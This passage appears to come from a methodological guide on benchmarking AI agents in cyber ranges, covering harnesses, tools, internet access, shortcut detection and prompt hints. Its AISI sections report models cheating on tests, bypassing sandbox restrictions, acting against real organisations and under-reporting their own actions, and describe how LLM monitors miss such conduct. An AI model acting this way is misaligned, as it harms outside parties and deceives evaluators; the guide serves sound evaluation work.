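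When the history no longer fits in the model's context window, the harness can truncate it, which deletes part of it, usually the oldest, or compact it, which keeps a summary. The difference matters in a range because a password found on the first machine may unlock the fifth hundreds of turns later. Lu and Chen suspect that truncation in Cybench and EnIGMA discarded useful findings and made the model repeat its analysis, though they can't isolate this cause from their totals.

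Performance may suffer well before the context window is full. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy dropped from 94% to 78% when the history filled 60% of the window, and to 61% at 80%. Their harness, PentestGPT-V2, records hosts, passwords and open connections in a database outside the history and gives the model only the entries relevant to its current target.

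Compaction doesn't always help. Lu and Chen tried an add-on in which a second, cheaper model compresses the history. With Codex, it cut the bill by about a quarter without changing the number of successes. With OpenCode, which already solved every task, it raised the bill by almost a third. With EnIGMA the bill rose as well, and successes fell from five to four. (With one run per task, a change of one success means little.)

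Harnesses also differ in how they handle failed commands and divide up work. Some automatically try a second tool when the first fails. Some start sub-agents, which each do a small job with a fresh history and return only the result. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that adding a search sub-agent raised software-repair scores by 2.1 to 2.2 points, enough to reverse the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Since the gain was about the same for every model, the order presumably reverses only when one model has the sub-agent and the other doesn't.

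When a model declares that it is finished, one harness may end the run while another tells it to keep going. This could matter a lot for models that stop early. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, GPT-5.6-Luna made a median of 86 tool calls per run, compared with 138 to 152 for the other three models, and had the lowest success rate. Grok Code Fast 1 used an average of only 23 of the 60 turns that Al-Kaswan and colleagues allowed. A harness that prompted them to continue might have raised both models' scores, or only made their failed runs more expensive.

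A tester can find most of these problems in the logs. Signs of a poor fit between model and harness include many rejected tool calls, repeated commands, passwords that the agent found but never used, and runs that end with most of the budget left. Some of these are also signs of a weak model, so the tester has to run the same model in another harness to identify the cause.

### The tools on the attacking machine

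Liu and colleagues gave all six of their agents the same attacking machine. It had network scanners, programs for finding hidden web pages, tunnelling software for relaying traffic through a captured host, collections of exploits, password-testing programs, and compilers and scripting languages. The agents also got short instructions for some of the tools and could install others during the run. (Web search is a tool too, but it carries the separate risk that an agent looks up the solution.)

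Giving every agent the same tools removes one confounder, but agents may still use them differently. On the web track, most agents relied on a basic web client and Python scripts. Only GPT-5.5 visibly used a program for finding hidden pages, and Liu and colleagues think this may have helped it. If every agent had the program and its instructions, choosing to use it is part of the skill the test should measure. If a tester had forgotten to install it, GPT-5.5's score would probably have fallen more than the others'.

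Instructions for using tools can matter as much as the tools themselves. Deng and colleagues added missing tool documentation and usage instructions to PentestGPT, an older harness for security testing. Its success rate on XBOW, a set of 104 web puzzles, rose from 27% to 38%. For PentestGPT-V2, they wrapped 38 tools in interfaces that check the model's input and standardize the output. They also added ready-made sequences of tools and a searchable manual, and together these changes raised the score from 54% to 68%. The wrappers are part of the harness, even though the underlying programs are the same, so a list of installed tools doesn't fully describe what an agent had to work with.

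Better tools seem to help most on short tasks. Deng and colleagues examined 200 failed runs and attributed 42% of the failures to missing tools, wrong commands, misread output or gaps in knowledge, and the other 58% to poor planning or lost information. Better tooling resolved 68% of the failures on XBOW, where a task usually takes one to three steps. On GOAD, a simulated Windows network with five target machines, 79% of the failures persisted even with better tooling. Cyber ranges are more like GOAD than XBOW, so once the standard tools are in place, memory and planning probably matter more than adding tools.

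### The same harness for every model

Jiang and colleagues tested four models on RangeBench, their collection of ranges, with one harness, one prompt and one set of tools. Al-Kaswan and colleagues did the same for ten models with smolagents, an open-source harness. This design measures how well each model does in one particular harness, and no model gets a tool or memory system from the harness that the others lack.

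A shared harness can still suit one model better than another. Al-Kaswan and colleagues concede that some models may do better with other prompts or harnesses, and they leave open whether their ranking would hold elsewhere. They accept this because building a separate system for each model would be impractical and would make the results harder to compare. Their harness also limited which models they could test, since each one had to work with its text-based tool loop and have a context window of at least 250,000 tokens.

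*PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long office tasks in several languages, shows that the choice of harness can affect some models much more than others. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.3% in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex, while GLM-5.1's scores differed by at most 0.9 points across harnesses. If a tester ran both models in Codex, the comparison would look fair because the conditions were the same, but Claude would score more than 22 points lower than in Claude Code, and GLM at most 0.9 points lower.

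Models run in the same harness can still differ in their API settings. Jiang and colleagues set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to 0 for three models, but Kimi-K3's provider allowed nothing below 1. They therefore describe their results as a ranking of models together with their API settings.

### Each model in its maker's harness

Liu and colleagues ran each model in its maker's harness where one was available. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1 had none, so they ran in Claude Code. This design is closer to what a customer would use, and it avoids forcing a model into an unfamiliar format. But it measures each model and harness as a pair, so repeating the runs won't separate the model's contribution from the harness's.

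A little algebra shows why. Let *S*(A, X) be the score of model A in harness X. If A runs in X and B runs in Y, the difference between their scores is

*S*(A, X) − *S*(B, Y) = [*S*(A, X) − *S*(B, X)] + [*S*(B, X) − *S*(B, Y)].

The first bracket compares the two models in the same harness, and the second compares the two harnesses running the same model. Both contain *S*(B, X), which nobody measured. In AgentCyberRange, GPT-5.5 in Codex led Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code by 16.7 points on the three-run average. To work out how much of that lead came from the model and how much from the harness, Liu and colleagues would have needed to run Claude in Codex or GPT-5.5 in Claude Code. This seems feasible, since their software runs both harnesses through a common interface.

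Three of the six models shared a harness, Claude Code. In it, Claude Opus 4.7 led GLM-5.1, the last of the three, by only 3.7 points on average, or about one and a half targets per run if there were 41 targets. Claude also had the advantage of running in its own maker's harness. Using another company's harness may not have hurt GLM-5.1 much, given its steady scores on the office tasks in *PolyWorkBench*, but those tasks are weak evidence about network attacks.

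A model doesn't always perform best in its maker's harness, so testing it only there may understate what it can do. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compared 66 configurations of models, harnesses and tasks, and found that the best harness for Claude, GPT, GLM and DeepSeek changed from one benchmark to the next. Kimi's best harness on all three benchmarks was openJiuwen, which is not its maker's harness.

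### How much the harness matters on cyber tasks

Deng and colleagues ran five security harnesses with each of four models, so their results separate the effect of the harness from the effect of the model. The table gives the percentage of XBOW tasks solved, using the best of three trials.

| Harness | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | 27 | 42 | 36 | 39 |
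| AutoPT | 28 | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| PentestAgent | 34 | 49 | 42 | 46 |
| VulnBot | 39 | 45 | 44 | 46 |
| Cochise | 34 | 43 | 39 | 39 |

Changing the harness changed a model's score by 9 to 12 points, and changing the model within a harness changed the score by 7 to 15. The models ranked nearly the same in all five harnesses. GPT-5 came first in four and trailed Claude Sonnet 4 by one point, or about one task, in VulnBot. Any of the five would have been a reasonable harness to use for every model. Running different models in different harnesses could have ranked them wrongly, because GPT-5 in AutoPT scored six points less than Claude in PentestAgent.

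Deng and colleagues argue that the advantages of these designs fade as models improve, and they report that the gap between harnesses shrank by about half from GPT-4o to GPT-5. The best harness's relative lead over the worst did shrink that much, from 44% to 22.5%, but its lead in percentage points fell only from 12 to 9.

The gap between harnesses grew again with PentestGPT-V2. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.2 solved 50% to 61% of XBOW tasks in four older harnesses and 85% in PentestGPT-V2. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 51% to 60% in the older harnesses and 91% in PentestGPT-V2. On GOAD, both models captured four of the five machines with PentestGPT-V2, while no older harness captured more than two. The developers were testing their own system, but the XBOW gains are much larger than the variation of two or three points they report between trials.

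Liu and colleagues later tested PentestGPT-V2 on some hard range cases that none of their six agents had solved without hints. With the same attacking machine, prompt and budget, PentestGPT-V2 didn't solve any of them either. It could scan the network and test for vulnerabilities, but it didn't search systematically for the passwords and internal documents that would have helped it get further. Liu and colleagues conclude that a specialised design doesn't by itself overcome the main obstacles in their ranges.

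The test is good evidence about those cases, but it can't show whether PentestGPT-V2 is better or worse on average. The general harnesses had already scored zero on every case tested, so the specialised one couldn't score lower. It might have gained or lost many hosts on the other cases in the benchmark. The description of the test also omits which model ran inside PentestGPT-V2, and a weaker model could have offset the benefit of a better harness.

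The largest effect comes from Incalmo, a system Singer and colleagues built for attacks on networks with many machines. In Incalmo, the model writes short programs made of high-level actions, such as scanning a network, moving to another machine or copying data out, instead of writing each command itself as it would in an ordinary harness. Conventional software then carries out each action, using a library of known exploits where necessary. Other parts of the system record what the agent has learned about the network, work out possible attack paths and maintain access to captured machines.

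With Incalmo, Claude Sonnet 4 obtained at least one critical asset in 37 of 40 simulated networks, each with 22 to 50 hosts. With a plain command line and a prompt written with an expert's help, it succeeded in 3. With Incalmo, even small models such as Claude Haiku 3.5 succeeded in most of the networks. With the plain command line, 47% to 90% of the agent's tasks were irrelevant to the attack, depending on the model, and many of the relevant ones failed because of incorrect commands.

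The scores of 37 and 3 out of 40 measure different skills. In Incalmo the model plans, while the harness supplies and runs the exploits. The higher score is the right one for an attacker who has such a system, but it is weak evidence of whether the model can write a working exploit. Both scores are also outdated. Models from 2026 have completed AISI's 32-stage network attack, so it's unclear how much the harness would still improve their results.

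Evidence from software repair suggests that some of it would disappear. *Beyond the Model* (2026) compared SWE-agent with a much simpler version of itself. The full version added 9.6 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 4.1 for the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. But the gain didn't shrink steadily as models got stronger in every model family, perhaps because the weakest models couldn't use a complex harness.

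On security puzzles, the choice of harness seems to matter more as the tasks get harder. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) tried five harnesses on 33 Cybench puzzles. Two each solved six of the seven easiest puzzles, while another solved none in the two hardest groups. The fifth harness solved ten puzzles, including one that no other harness solved. Each harness had only one attempt per puzzle, so that one success could be luck. A tester who combines successes from several harnesses should compare the total with what one harness solves in the same number of attempts.

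### Large effects that leave the ranking alone

A harness can change every score a great deal without changing the order of the models. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites results on a small set of software-repair tasks where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one harness and 34% in another, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. Both lost 34 points, so Claude led by 22 in either harness. The weaker harness would still have badly misled anyone who wanted to know the models' absolute level of skill.

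*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) gives the best reason to worry less about harnesses. It estimated the separate effects of models and harnesses across many benchmarks, and the range of the model effects was 5.2 times as large as the range of the harness effects. This ratio depends on which models and harnesses are included, and adding one very weak model would increase it. The ratio also compares average effects, so a harness that helps one model and hurts another could appear to make no difference.

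How much a ranking changes with the harness depends on the task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured the agreement between rankings from different harnesses on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard and 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web. Neither is a cyber benchmark, and the second estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from almost 0 to 0.58. But the difference between the two is a good reason to measure agreement on the cyber range being used instead of relying on a figure from another benchmark.

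### Crossing two models with two harnesses

The smallest useful experiment runs two models in each of two harnesses. The harnesses should differ in design, for example a simple common one and one built by a model's developer. Everything else stays the same, including the ranges, the attacking machine, the tool instructions and the budget.

Before the main runs, the tester should try all four combinations on an easy range and check the logs for rejected calls and lost output. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a harness that scored 19.1% on a benchmark with a minimal connection to it and 73.4% with a complete one. That difference reflects the tester's integration work. The budget also has to suit both harnesses. In a second comparison the paper cites, one harness used 65 times as many input tokens as another with the same model, and scored lower. Because popular harnesses get more than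 two new versions a day, the tester should use one version throughout and report which one, as Liu and colleagues did.

Suppose the tester makes 40 runs of each combination and gets these results (the numbers are invented):

| | Harness X | Harness Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 28 of 40 (70%) | 16 of 40 (40%) | 55% |
| Model B | 20 of 40 (50%) | 22 of 40 (55%) | 52.5% |
| A minus B | +20 points | −15 points | +2.5 points |

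A tester who used only X would report that A is better by 20 points, and one who used only Y would report that B is better by 15. If A's maker built X and B's maker built Y, testing each model in its maker's harness would put A ahead by 15 points, 70% to 55%. Two explanations of that lead are equally correct. One is that A leads by 20 in X and B gains 5 by moving to Y, and the other is that A trails by 15 in Y and gains 30 by moving to X. A's average lead across the two harnesses is 2.5 points, which makes the models look about equal, though they aren't in either harness.

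The interaction is how much the gap between the models changes with the harness. Here it is 20 − (−15) = 35 points. An interaction near zero means the harness barely affects the comparison, as with the two models that both lost 34 points.

Luck affects the interaction more than a single score because the interaction combines four noisy success rates. Its 95% margin is 1.96 times the square root of the sum of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* across the four combinations, where *p* is the success rate and *n* the number of runs. Here the margin is about 30 points, so the interaction probably lies between 5 and 65 points. The lead in each harness has a margin of about 21 points. The tester can be fairly confident that the harness changes the comparison, but not that A really wins in X or that B wins in Y.

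Reducing the margin on the interaction to 10 points would take about 365 runs of each combination. Even the original 160 runs would cost about $27,000 at $168 each, the median price of a successful run on Zero Energy with GPT-6.2 Astra. Scoring by milestones usually takes fewer runs because it uses more information from each one. The formula assumes independent runs. If the 40 runs are repeated attempts at a few ranges, the margin for a claim about ranges in general will be wider than the formula gives.

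*The Harness Is the Model* (2026), a study of compliance with banking rules, tested four models in five harnesses, with 156 cases for each combination. One Qwen model ranked first in one harness, with 93.6%, and last in another, with 82.1%. The test for an interaction between model and harness across the whole experiment gave a *p*-value of 0.07, which is suggestive but not conclusive. If an experiment has only ten runs per combination, failing to find an interaction doesn't show that there isn't one.

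How the tester uses the table depends on what the score is for. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends using several harnesses when evaluating a model, and treating the harness as part of the system when evaluating a product. To estimate the most each model can do, the tester should take its better result, which is 70% for A and 55% for B. The better of two noisy results tends to overstate what a model can do, so the tester should then do fresh runs of each model in the harness where it scored higher. A tester who can use only one harness can still publish a useful result, but should report it as a result for "model A in harness X", with the version number.

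## Deciding on internet access and discounting shortcut solutions

A real attacker who meets an unfamiliar program can read its manual online, look up its known flaws and download a tool. An offline agent has only what the tester installed and what the model remembers from training, so an offline test may understate its skill. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute used to give agents open internet access in its cyber ranges because it wanted to match the conditions of a capable human attacker and because agents needed to download tools.

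Internet access can also make a score too high. An agent may find a published solution and copy it, or look for the answer on a system outside the range. Points earned this way are poor evidence that the agent could attack a network nobody has written about.

Internet access can also make runs depend on one another. Testers can restore the attacking machine and the targets to clean copies, but not the public internet. In AISI's tests in July 2026, one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had created. Later agents working on the same task found and used them, so their runs did not start fresh.

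An agent may have internet access even when its prompt states that it has none. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026), Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cyber evaluation runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. The models had been told they were offline, but a misconfiguration left them connected, and they gained access to three real organisations. A tester should check the block from the attacking machine before the first run and check the network logs afterwards.

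### Published solutions

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case of an agent looking up answers. The study tested agents on Dante, a commercial training network with 15 machines and 27 flags, which are hidden strings that prove a stage is complete. Claude Opus 4.6 captured 14 flags in about eight hours as a single agent. It captured 19 as a team, in which one agent starts several others and they share a communication channel.

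The team of agents seemed to be ahead by 18.5 percentage points, but it had retrieved public write-ups, which are step-by-step solutions by people who have already completed a challenge. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues invalidated the run and could verify only 14 of the 19 flags as legitimate, which eliminated the team's lead. Without this check, a reader would have concluded that teams of agents are much better than single agents.

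Al-Kaswan and colleagues faced this risk on every task because they chose only challenges with public write-ups, which they used to derive their checkpoints. Their agents can reach the web only through a search tool. The software removes direct references to the flag and to known write-ups from the search results before an agent sees them.

A filter like this can miss pages its makers don't know about, such as a forum post that gives away one step. Little seems to have leaked here, since an agent with a full solution should have scored much more than the best model's 35%. But neither a filter nor an offline range protects against a write-up that the model read during training. A range whose solution nobody has published is safer. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used non-public scenarios in their later tests, from a company that runs military and government exercises.

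A tester can also keep much of the legitimate benefit of the internet by copying manuals, software packages and collections of known exploits to a server inside the range. The agent can then look up how a tool works but can't search the web for the challenge by name.

### Rule-breaking in AISI's cyber tests

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) covers several kinds of behaviour, including looking up solutions. AISI counts an action as cheating if it falls outside the task's scope or breaks its rules, and the model takes it as a shortcut to the goal. The term doesn't imply intent to deceive. The tasks were capture-the-flag puzzles, and no prompt encouraged the models to cheat.

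All five models tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's charts and a count for GPT-5.4 of 67 out of 475 runs. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* says that each model had 475 runs, so the other counts in the table are the rates multiplied by 475.

| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat | Share of runs |
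|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60 | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 7.8% |

The 6.3-point gap between the first and last models has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The three OpenAI models are too close together to rank. Both comparisons assume that the runs are independent. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and its rate of cheating, and thinks the details of training matter more.

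These are rates of attempts, and an attempt may fail or earn no points. If every detected attempt had produced a false success, the scores would have been 14.1 points too high for GPT-5.4 and 7.8 for Mythos Preview. AISI says people review the transcripts (records of what each agent wrote and did) for all its published capability results. It also says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated those results.

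Models also cheat in different ways. The Decoder reports that the GPT models mostly attacked systems other than the target or searched the internet for solutions, while the Claude models more often bypassed the restrictions of their test environment. Cutting off internet access would therefore probably prevent more of the shortcuts taken by the GPT models than by the Claude models. It wouldn't stop an agent from probing the evaluation software for the answer, which was also common in AISI's tests.

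Some attempts to cheat seem to be responses to a faulty test. AISI accidentally gave one model an impossible task. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert. A fault in the range can also raise a score without any rule-breaking, by shortening the attack path.

### Why the rates are lower bounds

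AISI used a second language model as a monitor to read each run's reasoning and actions and label both individual actions and the run as a whole. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on cases that people had already identified, to estimate how many it missed. Because the monitor can still miss cases, AISI treats the cheating rates as lower bounds. If it missed a fifth of the runs with cheating, GPT-5.4's true rate would be 17.6%. Treating the rates as lower bounds also assumes that few false alarms remain.

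The monitor may not detect cheating equally well in every model. Claude Opus 4.7 controls how much reasoning it writes, and The Decoder reports that the model wrote none for 87% of its cheating actions. AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. With less reasoning to read, a monitor relies more on the commands, which may look innocent out of context. Part of the measured difference in cheating between models could therefore come from differences in detection.

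Asking the model afterwards whether it cheated is an even weaker check. AISI found that models didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Even when models acknowledged an action, they often called it allowed, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. A model that misunderstands the rules can break them and honestly deny cheating.

Written reasoning can help a reviewer understand a run, but reasoning that doesn't mention an unauthorised action is weak evidence that the model didn't take one. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of its cases. In other cases, models considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

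### How the scoring rule changes the result

Once a tester has found the shortcuts, they can score the affected runs in three simple ways. Suppose an agent makes 20 runs, succeeding legitimately in 8, failing in 6 and reaching the goal by a shortcut in 6.

| Treatment of the six shortcut runs | Score | What it assumes about those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 8 of 20 (40%) | Without the shortcut, all six would have failed |
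| Drop | 8 of 14 (57%) | Without it, they would have succeeded as often as the other runs |
| Count as successes | 14 of 20 (70%) | Without it, all six would have succeeded |

The agent's legitimate success rate in these runs must lie between the results of the first and last rules, because anywhere from none to all of the six would have succeeded without the shortcut. Dropping the six runs always gives a result within this range, but as with refused runs, the score is too high if the agent would have failed most of them without the shortcut.

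The way cheating is scored can make one estimate more than 20 times another. In METR's June 2026 evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at a 50% success rate is 11.3 hours if runs with cheating count as failures, about 71 hours if METR drops them, and over 270 hours if they count as successes.

These estimates concern software tasks, not cyber ranges, and METR calls none of them robust. The large differences between them probably also reflect how METR calculates a time horizon, which is the task length at which a curve fitted to success rates crosses 50%. If the curve falls slowly, a few more successes on long tasks can move that point a long way, even beyond the longest task in the test. By contrast, counting shortcut runs as successes rather than failures can change a plain success rate by at most their share of all runs.

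Counting shortcuts as failures is usually the best choice for a headline score, because it doesn't credit the agent with a skill it never showed. But it underestimates the agent's ability if the agent takes shortcuts on tasks it could have solved legitimately. Publishing the result under all three rules lets readers see whether a ranking depends on the choice of rule.

### AISI's change of conditions in autumn 2026

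On 4 August 2026 AISI disclosed that some of its agents had acted against real people and organisations during a cyber-range test the week before. It had run seven models 122 times on two ranges, with open internet access and with the developers' misuse filters switched off. In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions outside the test's scope, including an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

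AISI's figures imply that this happened in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35, and none of the 44 runs by the other five models. The nine runs are weaker evidence about Mythos 5 than they seem, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. Some runs also had a faulty prompt that led the agent to believe the task had no solution within its scope. But agents sometimes acted this way even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended.

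AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) announces tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring of tests and a reassessment of test design, and says that most testing could resume. By October AISI had removed internet access from agents under test.

AISI's scores from before and after the change were therefore measured under different conditions. The difference is probably largest for cyber ranges, since AISI said in August that it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. Mythos Preview's results on The Last Ones, from April and May, predate the change. The Zero Energy results came out in December, so those agents presumably worked offline.

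Testing newer models without internet access probably makes progress look slower than it is. AISI was already reviewing its published results for cheating, so newer models mainly lose legitimate uses of the internet. The loss may be small if the attacking machine has everything they need.

AISI could measure the effect of internet access by running an older model again on the same range, changing only internet access. If the older model scored 60% online and 50% offline, and its successor scored 65% offline, the improvement would be 15 points, but comparing the published scores of 60% and 65% would show only 5. Ten runs in each condition wouldn't be enough, because the 10-point difference between online and offline would have a 95% margin of error of about 43 points.

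### Checking the transcripts

A transcript check has to find out where the agent got each piece of information that earned it points. The following order keeps the manual work manageable:

1. Before the first run, write down which systems, sources and actions are in scope. Otherwise reviewers have to settle doubtful cases when they already know how each decision changes the score.
2. Save the commands, their output, any written reasoning and the network logs. A commercial platform may limit this. Dante, for example, doesn't let testers collect logs from its machines.
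3. Have an automated monitor read every run, and test it first on known shortcuts and known legitimate runs.
4. Read every successful run and every flagged run by hand. For each flag or milestone, trace the evidence back through the transcript. If an agent uses a password that appears in no earlier output, the reviewer needs to find out whether it was a guess, a memory from training or something the agent looked up.
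5. Read a random sample of the remaining runs. If 50 of them contain no shortcut, the true rate among such runs could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence.
6. Record the reason for each decision, and have a second person judge the doubtful cases without seeing which model made the run.

AISI offers two open-source tools for this work. Inspect Scout analyses transcripts, and Transect helps reviewers follow an agent's work, decide what to examine closely and check their interpretations against the record.

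### Rescoring or rerunning

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues rescored the team's run by separating the 14 verified flags from the five they rejected. This takes little effort and works well when each flag requires separate work and the shortcut came late. The result is still an estimate, because a write-up may have helped with some of the 14 flags, and without write-ups the team might have used the time to earn some of the other five.

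Rerunning is better than discounting the shortcut when the shortcut came early and the rest of the attack depended on it. It is also better when the range uses an all-or-nothing score, since there is no partial credit to keep, or when an agent used something an earlier run had left behind. The tester should close the shortcut first, then repeat all the runs, including those without a problem.

Repeating only the affected runs can bias the score upward. Suppose the agent in the 20-run example cheats only when it would otherwise fail, so its true success rate is 40%. If the tester replaces the six shortcut runs with new ones, about 2.4 of them will succeed, and the score will rise to 10.4 out of 20, or 52%. The agent gets a second chance at six runs it would have failed, which a model that fails without cheating doesn't get.

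## Writing the prompt and deciding how much to reveal

A prompt that gives too much away lets the agent skip part of the attack, just as finding a published solution online would. A prompt can also make the score too low, for example by leaving out something that any real attacker would know.

Testers use "prompting" to mean three things, which affect a score in different ways. The first is information about the target, such as a map of the network, which changes the task. The second is instructions on how to work, such as an order to keep going until the budget runs out, which change how much effort the agent makes and what it works on. The third is the wording of that information and those instructions. Tuning the wording to one model is a form of elicitation.

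A sentence in the prompt is target information if it could be false in another range. It is a working instruction if it tells the agent what to do and would make sense in any range. Two prompts that contain the same facts and instructions differ only in wording.

### The AgentCyberRange prompt

Liu and colleagues publish their prompt templates, and the one for the ranges contains a lot of target information and working instructions. It gives the addresses of the entry points and names the files that the agent must write as proof. Even at Level-0, the template gives away a little more than the entry points. It reveals that some of them may be hardened or decoys, and that the agent can reach deeper hosts only through a machine it has captured. A real attacker would have to find this out.

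The working instructions describe the usual cycle of a range attack and tell the agent to repeat it from each captured machine. They also explain that capturing many hosts as an ordinary user usually scores higher than taking full control of one. This advice suits a benchmark that counts hosts, but it would be poor advice in a test where the agent has to reach one well-protected database.

The template includes the 500-turn limit and an instruction to use as many turns as possible. That instruction should reduce the disadvantage of models that tend to stop early, though some models may follow it more closely than others. The template omits the two-hour timeout, which was probably the tighter limit for some models. An agent that expects hundreds more turns may put off important work and run out of time.

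The template also states twice that the work is authorised, which may affect how often a model refuses.

Al-Kaswan and colleagues give much less guidance. They tell the agent that it is a security specialist on an authorised test, give it the target's address and the flag format, and ask it to work methodically. The agent has to come up with its own strategy, so their benchmark tests planning more than AgentCyberRange does.

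Liu and colleagues gave all six models the same prompt wording, with Markdown headings and short commands. They could have kept the content and changed the format for each model. For example, Anthropic's documentation recommends XML tags for structuring Claude's prompts. They didn't test any model-specific prompts, so evidence on the effect of tailoring prompts has to come from other studies.

### What happened when the prompt revealed more

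AgentCyberRange has three levels of target information. Level-1 adds a network map for the ranges and the addresses of the vulnerable pages for the web track. Level-2 adds specific weaknesses for the ranges, such as known software flaws or the location of a leaked password, and the type of each flaw for the web track. The table gives Pass@3 (Avg.) in percent.

| Model | Ranges, Level-0 | Ranges, Level-1 | Ranges, Level-2 | Web, Level-0 | Web, Level-1 | Web, Level-2 |
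|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.71 | 32.51 | 46.34 | 16.06 | 32.12 | 33.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15.04 | 10.56 | 30.08 | 14.55 | 20.61 | 23.94 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 13.02 | 12.98 | 17.88 | 12.42 | 21.52 | 20.00 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12.20 | 10.56 | 16.24 | 8.18 | 14.55 | 20.61 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11.37 | 10.56 | 14.66 | 8.18 | 14.85 | 14.85 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 5.68 | 6.51 | 13.02 | 3.03 | 12.12 | 10.00 |

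In the ranges, the two strongest models gained about 15 points from Level-0 to Level-2, while the other four gained between 3 and 7. Almost all of the gain came from telling the models the specific weaknesses, and giving them the map alone helped little. On the web track, giving the page addresses helped every model, and also giving the types of flaw added much less for most of them.

The paper's text gives the largest gain from the page addresses as 21.81 points, but the largest in its tables is 19.09 points, for GPT-5.5 on Pass@3 (Max). On the three-run average, the largest gain is 16.06 points, also for GPT-5.5.

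Claude's lower score with the map may have little to do with the map itself. Claude used an average of 20.5M tokens at Level-1, about half the 40.0M it used at Level-0 and the 41.1M at Level-2, and the tables don't show why.

### Why hints help some models more

A hint removes one step of the attack, so its value depends on how well the agent can do the rest. Suppose agent P finds 30% of the flaws and can exploit half of any set of flaws it knows about, so it scores 15%. Agent Q finds 75% but can exploit only a fifth of any set it knows about, so it also scores 15%. If the prompt tells both agents where every flaw is, P scores 50% and Q scores 20%.

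This fits the web results, where finding the vulnerable page seems to be a major obstacle. GPT-5.5 detected 35% of the flaws two interactions away from the starting page, but only 11% of those six away. A network map helps less because the agent still has to find a weakness in each host and build a route to the next one.

Some models may also be unable to use the extra text. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), adding write-ups to the prompt helped every model tested solve more puzzles. In *DefenderBench* (2025), adding related web pages to multiple-choice security questions improved performance for most models but sharply reduced it for Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model that handles long text poorly.

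Luck could also explain part of the difference between models. GPT-5.5 gained 11 points more than GLM-5.1 in the ranges, but if there were 41 targets and every attempt was independent, the 95% margin of error on this difference is about 15 points. On the web track, Qwen-3.7-Max's Pass@1 fell from 26.36% at Level-1 to 12.73% at Level-2, while its three-run average fell by only 1.5 points. A tester who ran each level once would have concluded that naming the type of flaw halved Qwen's score.

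The same caution applies to a change in the web ranking. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was 4.2 points behind Qwen at Level-0 and 0.6 points ahead at Level-2. Each model made 330 attempts per level (three runs on each of 110 flaws), so DeepSeek went from 14 successes behind to 2 ahead. The two models are about equal at Level-2, and even the smaller gap could be due to luck.

How much to reveal depends on the attacker the tester has in mind. Level-0 suits an outsider who starts with little knowledge, and Level-1 suits someone who has obtained a map, perhaps from a former employee. Level-2 is most useful for diagnosis. If an agent fails at Level-0 but succeeds at Level-2, it can probably carry out the attack but can't find the way in. If it fails at both, better searching alone is unlikely to help. Publishing all three levels, as Liu and colleagues do, lets readers choose the one closest to their question.

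### How much wording matters on cyber tasks

Few studies have changed the prompt on cyber tasks while keeping the model fixed, and many of those changed more than the wording. *DefenderBench* compared a basic agent with one whose prompt included the sentence "Let's think step by step." Adding the sentence improved most models' results, but its effect on the five non-interactive tasks was inconsistent. GPT-3.5 gained 1.4 points on those tasks and Llama 3.2 1B gained 1.2. Newer models that already reason before acting would probably gain less.

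*Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models into Lightweight Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) found a larger effect. A revised prompt raised a language model's average reward for defending a simulated network by about 35%, to roughly 70, over ten runs of 50 episodes each. The revision told the model to consider factors such as each host's importance and any suspicious activity, so it changed the content of the instructions as well as their wording. The researchers also kept revising the prompt until the results improved, so some of the gain may not carry over to other networks.

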